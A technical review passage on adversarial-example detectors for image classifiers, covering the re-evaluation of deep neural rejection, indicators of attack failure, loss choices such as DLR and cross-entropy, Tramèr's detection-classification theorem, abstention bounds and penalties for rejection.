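Two detectors can rank differently when both must accept the same share of clean images. Capelli and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 95% of correctly classified clean images passed. The table compares MACS on the vision transformer with feature squeezing, an older method that checks whether filtering the image changes the network's output. Neither method needs attacked images for training. The attacks could not be tailored to either detector.

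| Attack | AUROC, MACS | AUROC, feature squeezing | Attacks accepted, MACS | Attacks accepted, feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.85 | 0.83 | 51% | 37% |
| PGD | 0.87 | 0.81 | 53% | 48% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 16% |
| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.91 | 23% | 43% |

MACS had a higher AUROC against BIM and PGD but let more of both attacks through at the fixed threshold. On the VGG16, it had an AUROC of 0.79 against PGD and accepted 73% of the attacked images. AUROC also counts thresholds that would reject half of all clean images, so a detector can score well without being useful at a threshold that rejects 5% of them.

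## The re-evaluation that broke deep neural rejection

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in 2017, showing how misleading a detector's first test can be. They concluded that adversarial examples do not inherently have the properties those detectors looked for. In 2019, Carlini and others published guidelines for testing defences. Pintor and colleagues recount that a year later, a group including three people who wrote the guidelines found faulty evaluations of 13 defences that had appeared after the guidelines.

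To detect such faults, Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators of attack failure that a program can compute while testing a defence. They used these indicators to re-test seven published defences, including DNR, which nobody had previously shown to be vulnerable. Four of the paper's seven authors had also worked on DNR, and another was Carlini.

### Six signs of a failed attack

Each indicator looks for one way in which a search can miss an adversarial example that exists.

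| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Treat the faulty component as if it left its input unchanged when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | 100 tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
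| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model the attacker optimised against, but not the defended system | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget | Change the loss |

An evaluator checks the gradients and their stability on ten images before running the main attack, because the attack is pointless if either check fails. The unconstrained attack also needs only ten images.

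Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The fault may be especially common when the classifier can reject inputs, because an attacked image can pass through the accepted region of a wrong class and continue into empty space, where it is rejected. If the library returns only the last image, the evaluator records a rejection and misses the earlier success.

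A program can apply some of these fixes, but changing the loss takes someone who understands the defence. Passing all six checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### Why the attack on DNR stalled

Pintor and colleagues first attacked DNR with settings meant to follow its original evaluation. They ran 50 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.3 and did not rescale the gradient, so each step moved the image by 0.3 times the gradient. PGD often uses only the sign of each gradient component instead, which changes every pixel value by the full step size however small the gradient is.

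This makes a big difference against an RBF SVM. If every gradient component is 0.0001 in size, one step changes each pixel value by 0.00003, and 50 steps change it by at most 0.0015, about a twentieth of the budget of 0.031. A single step of 0.3 using only the signs would take every pixel value to the edge of the budget.

The incomplete-optimisation indicator measures whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. Let L_i be the lowest loss found by step i, and n the total number of steps. The indicator computes

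D = (L_{n−10} − L_n) / (L_0 − L_n)

and fires if D is at least 0.01. If the loss starts at 1.80, reaches 0.87 after 40 steps and ends at 0.80 after 50, then D is 0.07. The average for DNR was also about 0.07, measured on ten images, and the indicator fired on all 100 images in the main test. More steps would therefore probably have lowered the loss further.

This indicator can miss an attack that is stuck. If the loss falls for 20 steps and then stays level for 30, D is zero, just as it would be if the attack had found the best possible image. The unconstrained attack helps distinguish these cases. Adversarial examples certainly exist when there is no budget, so if that attack fails, the search must be faulty.

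Against DNR, the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images. Pintor and colleagues reported that the attack sometimes got trapped in the rejection region, where the SVM scores are almost flat. DNR did not trigger the two gradient checks, because a very small gradient is not exactly zero and a flat loss is stable.

### A loss that avoids rejection

Pintor and colleagues increased the number of iterations and changed the attack. They didn't give the new number or a formula, and described the new attack as one that "avoids minimizing the score of the rejection class". This wording is puzzling because an attacker wants the rejection class to have a low score. Since the old attack got trapped in the rejection region, they probably meant that the new one no longer gains anything by entering it.

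An illustrative loss with this effect, which does not come from the paper, is

L_θ(x′) = max(θ, s_y(x′)) − max s_j(x′), with j ranging over the real classes other than y

The attacker minimises this loss. Once the true class's score s_y falls below θ, only raising the best wrong score reduces the loss further. DNR's 2020 objective has s_y in place of max(θ, s_y), so lowering s_y still reduces that objective after the system has started rejecting the image.

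Changing the loss does not restore a vanished gradient, because if every wrong-class score is flat around the image, L_θ is flat too. The attacker also needs either a search that moves a useful distance when the gradient is small or a smoother copy of the classifier whose gradient it can follow, as in gamma smoothing.

### From 75% to 3%

DNR's robust accuracy was 75% under the first attack and 3% under the repaired attack. These figures presumably count rejections as successes for the defence, because Pintor and colleagues considered an attack to have failed if it got trapped in the rejection region.

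The paper's appendix gives DNR's budget as 0.031 without naming the data set or the norm. The images were almost certainly from CIFAR-10, because the main text gives budgets of 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The norm was probably ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, because the appendix names it for several of the other defences. An ℓ2 budget of 0.031 would also be too small to explain the result, since an undefended network in Sotgiu's tests kept 38% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, more than six times as large.

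An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, far more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.2 at which Sotgiu reported 53% for DNR, so the 3% does not directly contradict the 53%. The 75% and the 3% both come from the new experiment, not from the 2020 paper, whose attack used ℓ2 budgets and doubled its step lengths. The drop from 75% to 3% therefore shows how much the choice of attack mattered at one fixed budget.

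Pintor and colleagues tested 100 images. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 65% to 83% for the first result and 0.6% to 8.5% for the second, so chance cannot explain the drop. The intervals account only for the choice of test images, so a DNR system with other layers or another threshold might give a different result.

At the same budget, PGD reduced the robust accuracy of a standard network to 0% and that of an adversarially trained one to 48%. Rejecting a random tenth of inputs would have raised the standard network's robust accuracy to 10%. DNR's was 3%, so it did worse than random rejection if its threshold rejected 10% of clean images, as in the earlier tests. Pintor and colleagues did not report the false rejection rate.

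### Cross-entropy and the DLR loss

Pintor and colleagues also tried APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 to reduce manual tuning. APGD cut DNR's robust accuracy to 2% with a cross-entropy loss. With the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, accuracy fell only to 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss of a classifier:

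CE = −s_y + ln Σ exp(s_j)

The sum runs over all classes. The DLR loss is

DLR = −(s_y − max s_j) / (s_(1) − s_(3))

The maximum covers every class except y, and s_(1) and s_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores across all classes. The attacker tries to increase either loss. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the DLR unchanged, which helps against networks whose very large scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

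This property is harmful when the scores are almost equal. Pintor and colleagues found that DNR's scores tended towards the same value for images unlike the training data. The denominator then became extremely small and the DLR loss saturated. The table gives a constructed example with ten classes and θ = 0. The scores not shown are −1.0 in the first and last rows and −1.0001 in the middle row.

| Image | True class | Best wrong class | Third-highest score | DLR | Cross-entropy |
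|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean, labelled correctly | 1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.95 | 0.80 |
| attacked, rejected | −1.0003 | −1.0000 | −1.0001 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| attacked, accepted with a wrong label | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1.00 | 2.63 |

The DLR is highest for the rejected image, so an attacker who maximises it would prefer that image to the successful one. Cross-entropy ranks the two attacked images correctly. Cross-entropy is ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten scores are equal, and it can exceed that value only if some wrong class outscores the true one.

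The small denominator also magnifies meaningless differences. In the rejected row, lowering the true class's score by another 0.0001 raises the DLR from 3 to 4 but barely changes the cross-entropy. The search can therefore raise the DLR without bringing any wrong class closer to the threshold.

Cross-entropy is not always the better choice, as results for other defences show:

| Defence | First attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
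|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNR | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Detector of unstable decisions | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |

The detector in the second row measures how much the classifier's decision changes around an input. It also rejects inputs, and the DLR attack could not get past its rejection rule. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its softmax output saturates, which disables cross-entropy but not the DLR. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss so jagged that both versions of APGD did worse than an attack that averaged the loss over 2,000 random changes.

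APGD with cross-entropy beat the repaired attack on DNR by only one image in 100, which is too small a difference to show which attack was stronger. The incomplete-optimisation indicator still fired on a few images under APGD with cross-entropy, so DNR's true robust accuracy may be lower than 2%.

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six other published models. One was trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a network to give attacked images low confidence so that a threshold can reject them. This model's robust accuracy was 90% with either loss. But both attacks also failed on all ten images when there was no limit on how much they could change them, so the 90% is weak evidence that the defence works. Pintor and colleagues did not build a repaired attack for this model.

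### Which other results are in doubt

Pintor and colleagues did not re-test the other neural-rejection systems, so any conclusion about them is an inference. A poor search for adversarial inputs can only make a defence look stronger than it is, so attacks that succeeded, such as feature imitation against OpenMax, are not in doubt.

The iCub attack could have stalled in the same way, because its objective left out θ and the attack stopped wherever that objective was flat. The attack did defeat rejection at large budgets, so the accuracies at small and moderate budgets are more likely to be too high than those at large budgets.

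DNR's results on MNIST and ImageNet10 probably need the same correction as those on CIFAR-10, because the designers' search had to cross the same flat regions. DNR's lead over single-layer NR is especially doubtful, since DNR's second stage of SVMs weakens the gradients further.

The radio experiments may also have overstated robustness, because one attack took only a single gradient step per wrong class and the later PGD attack's loss did not include the threshold. Running both attacks on ten signals with no power limit would be a quick first check.

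The 2025 tests of contrastive auxiliary networks used attacks that did not account for the detector. This is a simpler problem, the one the transfer-failure indicator describes, and a better optimiser would not fix it.

### Defence-aware tests in 2026

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked every detector by targeting its own score. Their new detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, they generated images that fooled the classifier and weakened the verifier's support for the true class, then taught the verifier to give those images their original labels. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. They set a separate threshold for each predicted class, and the system rejected 5.1% to 5.6% of clean images.

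The table gives the share of images that got past each detector after fooling the classifier into choosing the attacker's target class. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Distance to class features, ℓ∞ | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier on hidden activations, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
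| Verifier, ℓ∞ | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, ℓ2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

In this comparison, the detector that measures distance to class features is the most similar to neural rejection, and it stopped at most 3% of the attacked images. The verifier stopped 43% to 49% under the ℓ∞ attack. Two other ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same results, so a badly tuned search is a less likely explanation. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not report whether the attack always succeeded without a budget.

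The verifier rejected only 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images altered by the ℓ2 attack, compared with 5.6% of clean ones. That attack had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, while the ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 1.7 on images of this size. The verifier's training used only ℓ∞ attacks, so the failure could come from the larger budget, the unfamiliar kind of change or both.

Nearly all of the verifier's advantage came from training it on attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, training without attacks raised the share of images that got past the verifier from 54% to 99.8%. The full method also makes the training images imitate the target class's hidden activations. Leaving out the imitation lowered the share that got past from 57% to 51%, but also lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

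A defence-aware attack can still have a poorly chosen loss. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, adapted a detector built for one network to work with another, and attacked the detector and classifier together. Their attacker maximises

L_classifier − L_detector

The first term is high when the classifier gives the true class little probability, and the second is low when the detector scores the image as clean. Averaged over all the experiments, the detector's AUROC rose as the attacks became more thorough, from 0.84 under a one-step attack to 0.87 under PGD with 20 steps and 0.91 under a version of APGD with 100 steps.

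This pattern is a warning sign, because an attacker with 100 steps can also use the image that a one-step attack finds. One possible explanation is the loss. With cross-entropy, the classifier term has no upper limit, so the attacker can keep increasing it long after the label has changed. Suppose one image has a classifier loss of 20 and a detector loss of 5, which gives an objective of 20 − 5 = 15, and another has losses of 3 and 0.1, which gives 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. The attacker chooses the first, although the detector gives it less than a 1% probability of being clean. The second would have fooled the classifier and received a 90% probability of being clean. Capping the classifier's loss once the label is wrong would remove this problem.

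### Testing a batch instead of one input

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of inputs for signs of an attack. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and compares its penultimate-layer features with those of recent inputs. One measure compares how widely the features are spread. For a set Z, the spread is

V(Z) = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of images in Z

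The similarity comes from a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. Spread is one minus the average similarity, and the measure is the squared difference between the spread of the reference set and that of the new batch. If the average similarity is 0.3 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.5, and the measure is 0.04. A second measure compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image several times.

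USAD combines the two measures and sets its threshold with a permutation test. The test pools the reference images and the new batch, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the combined measure for each split. USAD flags the batch if its measure is higher than about 95% of these values. If the batch and the reference images come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

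The defence-aware attack is designed to change the classifier's label while reducing the measure the test uses. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 batches that each test flagged at a budget of 4/255.

| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 inputs | Defence-aware, 10 inputs | Defence-aware, 20 inputs | Defence-aware, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise only | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
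| USAD, both measures | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread test looked perfect against ordinary PGD but caught fewer than one batch in five once the attacker targeted it. USAD did much better. This may be because an attacker struggles to reduce both measures at once, but the combined measure may also guide the attacker's search less well. Running the attacks designed for the separate measures against USAD could test this.

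The attacked batches in this table contain no clean inputs, which makes the attack easier to detect. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of batches with 20 attacked inputs but only 35% of batches with 10. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a small fraction of attacked inputs requires much larger batches. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore hide a single altered image among many ordinary ones.

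The false alarm rate also applies to whole batches, so at a 5% rate, a million clean inputs tested in 20,000 batches of 50 would trigger about 1,000 false alarms. A flag does not identify which inputs in a batch are suspicious, though Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each contributes to the measure. Harmless changes, such as a new camera or different lighting, could also alter the features enough to trigger the test, so the reference images have to match the system's operating conditions.

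## What theory says about detection and abstention

The re-evaluation of DNR concerns only one detector, and designers can always propose another, so it helps to have theorems that cover all detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to attacks of size ε can use it to build a classifier that never rejects inputs and is robust to attacks of size ε/2, though this classifier may be far too slow to run.

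### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr counts a detector as robust on a clean image x with true label y if it classifies x as y and either rejects every image within distance ε of x or classifies it as y. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
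2. Otherwise, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on x and that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. Any image x′ in the search lies within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

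The detector therefore either rejects x′ or labels it y, so the search cannot return a wrong label. It always returns a label, because the detector accepts the clean image x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The classifier can fail only on images where the detector fails, so its error rate is no higher than the detector's.

A one-dimensional example shows why the budget halves. Suppose ε = 4 and the clean input is a cup at 0. The detector labels inputs between −1 and 1 as cups, rejects everything else up to a distance of 4, and labels inputs beyond 4 as bottles. If an attacker moves the cup to 1.8, the search covers −0.2 to 3.8, and the only label it finds is cup. If the attacker moves it to 3, the search covers 1 to 5 and may return a bottle. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

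Tramèr also proved a converse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε to an image that the classifier mislabels. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of the attacker's image, so the detector rejects that image. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists for every norm but not for every metric. The detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

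### Checking a claimed robust accuracy

Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy of 75% at budget ε and a false rejection rate of 10%. Robust accuracy usually doesn't count rejections of clean images as errors, but Tramèr's measure does. For 25% of images, an attacker can find an altered version that the detector accepts with a wrong label. The detector also rejects 10% of clean images. Together, these errors affect at most 35% of images, since some images may have both faults. The detector is therefore robust in Tramèr's sense on at least 65% of images, so a classifier that is at least 65% robust at ε/2 must exist.

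The sum doesn't need a separate term for clean images that the detector accepts but that are mislabeled, as long as the 25% includes them. For papers that report only how many attacks a detector catches, Tramèr also adds the classifier's ordinary error rate.

DNR had a robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 under the first attack by Pintor and colleagues. If its threshold rejected 10% of clean images, the implied classifier would be 65% robust at 4/255. That would be unremarkable for CIFAR-10, where Tramèr gives about 79% at 4/255 for the best classifier of the time without extra training data. A RobustBench ranking reproduced in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website includes a 2023 classifier with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, and its accuracy at 4/255 must be at least as high.

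Tramèr's check would therefore not have flagged DNR's claimed 75%, although a better attack cut it to 3%. The claim was surprising mainly because DNR learns only from clean images. A standard network in the same tests had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, so the classifier implied by DNR's claim would have become robust without any adversarial training.

Many other detectors do fail the check. Tramèr examined 14 and found that the claims for 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table gives five examples, with accuracies as Tramèr defines them, and the claimed values are lower bounds.

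| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Anomaly detection | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Statistical test, "The odds are odd" | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

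Most of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Another paper in the survey used defence-aware attacks, but its MNIST budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often substitute a real picture of another digit, so the detector's high score meant the attack was weak.

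The check also works on newer detectors. The contrastive auxiliary networks combined with DNR averaged an F-measure of 95.5 against PGD at 16/255. If half of the test images were attacked, that score means the false rejection rate and the share of missed attacks total at most 9.4%. If a CIFAR-10 detector achieved this with a classifier that mislabels 5% of clean images, it would imply a classifier at least 85% robust at 8/255, some 14 points above the 2023 record. The attacks in that test did not target the detector, so a defence-aware attack would probably succeed much more often.

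### What the slow search leaves open

Step 2 of the construction is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a deep network. It would be especially hard for neural rejection, because the search starts from a rejected input, often in the flat region where attacks on DNR stalled. Tramèr's theorem therefore shows only that a good detector could be turned into a robust but slow classifier, not that a good detector is impossible. The existence of such a classifier is surprising only if slow classifiers are about as hard to make robust as fast ones.

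Tramèr thinks robust classifiers are probably hard to build even with much more computation, because a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. For one artificial problem, other researchers have proved that a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computation it uses. Tramèr's method of turning a robust detector into a robust classifier adds no data, and it uses extra computation only when classifying an input, which should help less than unlimited computation during training.

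This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Public rankings can't settle the matter either, because a classifier that searches for an accepted image would break RobustBench's rule against defences with an optimisation loop. The rationale for the rule is that such loops often just make gradient attacks harder.

For some artificial problems, robust classifiers exist but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn one. Tramèr's theorem doesn't exclude an efficient detector for those problems, so detection could be easier than classification in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, does not obey the triangle inequality.

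Certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness for each image, fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 when Tramèr wrote, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation clearly helps certification. With enough of it, one could in principle certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

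### Attackers confined to random directions

Tramèr limits how much the attacker can change the input. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) instead limits the attacker's movement in feature space. The paper's original title was *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, and the journal version appeared in 2023.

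In their model, a tiny change to an image can move its features any distance, an extreme form of the instability that Melis and colleagues measured in the iCub network. But for each image, the attacker can move the features only within a random line, plane or higher-dimensional subspace that passes through them. The attacker knows the classifier and the subspace, and can move the features to any point in it.

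Every classifier that must always answer fails against this attacker, even if the subspace is only a line and the classes form perfect clusters. For nearly all examples of at least one class, a random direction leads to a wrong label with a probability of about one half or more.

The proof uses a ball in feature space whose radius is much larger than the distance from its centre to almost any example. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball. Recentring the ball on one of that class's examples barely changes its contents, so a random point in it has at least about a 50% chance of getting another label. The attacker can reach that point by moving the example in its direction. With ten classes, some class fills at most a tenth of the ball, and the same argument gives a success rate of about 90%.

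A classifier that can abstain doesn't have to label the whole space. Balcan and colleagues use the label of the nearest training example if it is within a distance τ, and abstain otherwise. Let r be the distance from the clean image's features to the nearest training example of another class, m the number of training examples and n the number of feature dimensions. If the attacker's subspace is a line, the probability of a successful attack is at most

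m(τ/r)^(n − 1)

The attack succeeds only if the line passes within τ of a training example from a wrong class, which very few directions do in a high-dimensional space. With 10,000 training examples and 32 dimensions, as in the last hidden layer of DNR's MNIST network, the bound is about five in a million for τ = 0.5r and 16% for τ = 0.7r. For τ = 0.9r it exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. With 512 dimensions, as in the CIFAR-10 network, the bound is practically zero even for τ = 0.9r.

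The same argument applies to neural rejection if θ exceeds every bias, because each class then accepts only points within a fixed distance of its own support vectors. That distance replaces τ, but it can be large. With γ = 0.01, θ − b = 0.5 and support-vector weights totaling 1,000, the distance is about 28. The bound is then useful only if the other classes' support vectors are well over 28 away from the image's features.

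The threshold τ also has to be large enough to accept most clean images. Balcan and colleagues assume that N balls of radius τ/2 cover all but a share δ of the clean data, and that each ball holds at least a share β. Any two points in the same ball are at most τ apart, so one training example per ball is enough to accept everything in it. With probability 1 − η, a random training set of (1/β)·ln(N/η) examples includes one from every ball. For 100 balls that each hold at least 1% of the data, and η = 5%, this takes about 760 examples.

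Tight clusters that are far apart can satisfy both requirements. If the clusters are wide or close together, a lower τ stops more attacks but rejects more clean images. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a similar trade-off for two-class problems. In its model, abstention can improve robustness only by worsening performance on clean inputs, no matter where the designer chooses to abstain.

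### An attacker who chooses the direction

For neural rejection, the model's least realistic assumption is that the attacker moves in a random direction. A white-box attacker follows a gradient towards the wrong class or, as in LOTS, aims at a particular feature vector. In 32 dimensions with τ = 0.5r, a random line passes close enough to a given wrong-class example at most about once in two billion tries, but an attacker who can aim at that example and move any distance always succeeds.

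Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that no defence works against an attacker who can freely choose both distance and direction. In slides from a 2024 talk, *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?*, they answer no for a worst-case attacker. Abstention helps only if the directions are at least partly random.

The guarantee also covers directions that are not uniformly random, but the error bound then grows in proportion to κ, the highest probability density that any subspace can have. An attacker who aims more accurately concentrates the probability on a few subspaces, which raises κ. As the aim becomes perfect, κ grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

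The guarantee also weakens as the attacker can move the features in more directions. If those directions span a subspace with k dimensions, the exponent in the bound falls from n − 1 to n − k. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while DNR's last hidden layer has 512 activations, so an attacker can probably move the features at least a little in most directions. That would leave the exponent near zero.

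The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because real networks limit how far a small change to an image can move its features. But the attacks on OpenMax by Rozsa and colleagues suggest that this limit is often too loose to help, since changes that were hard to see were almost always enough to imitate another class.

The theorems may still explain why rejection works against attacks that ignore it, because those attacks don't try to move inputs close to the wrong class's training data. The theorems give no reason to expect rejection to stop a defence-aware attack, which does try to do this.

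### What a rejection should cost

In all of these results, rejecting an attacked input carries no penalty. Balcan and colleagues penalise only the rejection of clean inputs, choosing τ to minimise the robust error plus c times the share of clean inputs rejected. This is an adversarial version of Chow's rule, which weighs errors against rejections. As an example, they suggest c = 1/2 for a designer who would accept one more percentage point of rejections in exchange for two fewer points of error, but that exchange leaves the objective unchanged at c = 2. At c = 1/2, one more point of rejections is worth accepting for any reduction in error above half a point.

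Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejecting attacked inputs should also carry a penalty. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, even though the system could have read the sign correctly. They penalize rejection most when the change to the input is small, because a good classifier should handle small changes. The penalty is lower for larger changes, which can be harder to classify, so rejection may be the best response.

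A wrong label costs 1. For rejecting an image that the attacker has changed by a distance d, they consider two kinds of charge:

- The step loss is 1 if d is at most α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.
- The ramp loss is (1 − d/ε)^t, which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget.

For each image, the attacker chooses the change within the budget that causes the largest loss. The total robust loss is the average of these losses.

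The following constructed example compares two systems on 100 images at a budget of eight brightness levels. Neither system rejects any clean images.

| Worst result the attacker can force | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| none: the label stays correct | 40 | 40 |
| rejection, with a change of 1 level | 25 | 5 |
| rejection, but only with a change of at least 6 levels | 15 | 25 |
| a wrong label | 20 | 30 |

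If rejections carry no penalty, system A has a robust accuracy of 80% and system B has 70%. If rejecting a change of up to two levels counts as much as a wrong label, system A loses 25 points and system B loses 5, so they score 55% and 65%. With a linear ramp (t = 1), the penalty is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 for rejecting a change of one level and 0.25 for rejecting a change of six levels. System A's total loss is then 20 + 25 × 0.875 + 15 × 0.25 = 45.6 and system B's is 40.6, so they score 54% and 59%. If every rejection counts as an error, both score 40%.

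The effect was large for confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Pintor and colleagues had been unable to test properly. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the method rejected 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% when rejecting attacked images was not penalized. But for 99.3% of the images, Chen and colleagues found a change no larger than 0.02 that made the system reject. Counting rejections of changes up to that size as errors cut the score from 75.5% to 0.6%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their attacks left the method with 28% robust accuracy, even with no penalty for rejecting attacked images.

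Chen and colleagues' own defence resembles the detector in Tramèr's converse. The defence starts with an adversarially trained network and, for each input, runs PGD within a small radius to look for an image that the network labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. In *Playing it Safe* (2019), Laidlaw and Feizi had already considered rejecting inputs near a class boundary.

A theorem for two classes shows when rejection can work. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most eight levels, the underlying classifier labels every clean image correctly, and each image lies at least six levels from the class boundary. The system rejects any input within two levels of the boundary. An attacker must then change an image by at least four levels to force a rejection, and by more than eight to get a wrong label accepted. Without rejection, a change of just over six levels could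 produce a wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a radius of only about 1.4 levels, which they chose so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images it classified correctly. At 8/255, the system had 57% robust accuracy when rejecting an attacked image did not count as an error, compared with 50% for the same kind of network with a confidence threshold. The result easily passes Tramèr's check, since 57% robust accuracy at 4/255 would be unremarkable for a classifier.

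On MNIST, which method had the lower loss depended on the penalty for rejecting attacked images. With no penalty and a perturbation budget of 0.3, the new defence had a loss of 0.042 and the confidence threshold had 0.060. With a ramp loss of t = 2, the new defence had a loss of 0.130 and the confidence threshold had 0.075. The new defence rejected many digits with larger perturbations that the confidence-threshold system could still classify.

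A penalty for rejection that depends on the size of the change doesn't suit every application. If a car stops whenever it rejects a sign, the stop does the same harm whether the attacker changed the sign's pixels by one intensity level or eight. In that case, an evaluator should count every rejection as an error.

Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows robust accuracy for every fraction of the perturbation budget from 0 to 1, counting a rejection as an error if the input was perturbed by no more than that fraction. Readers can use it to decide how heavily to penalize rejections. The published experiments on NR and DNR don't provide enough data for such a curve because their attacks searched only for inputs that would get wrong labels. The curve also requires attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a rejection.
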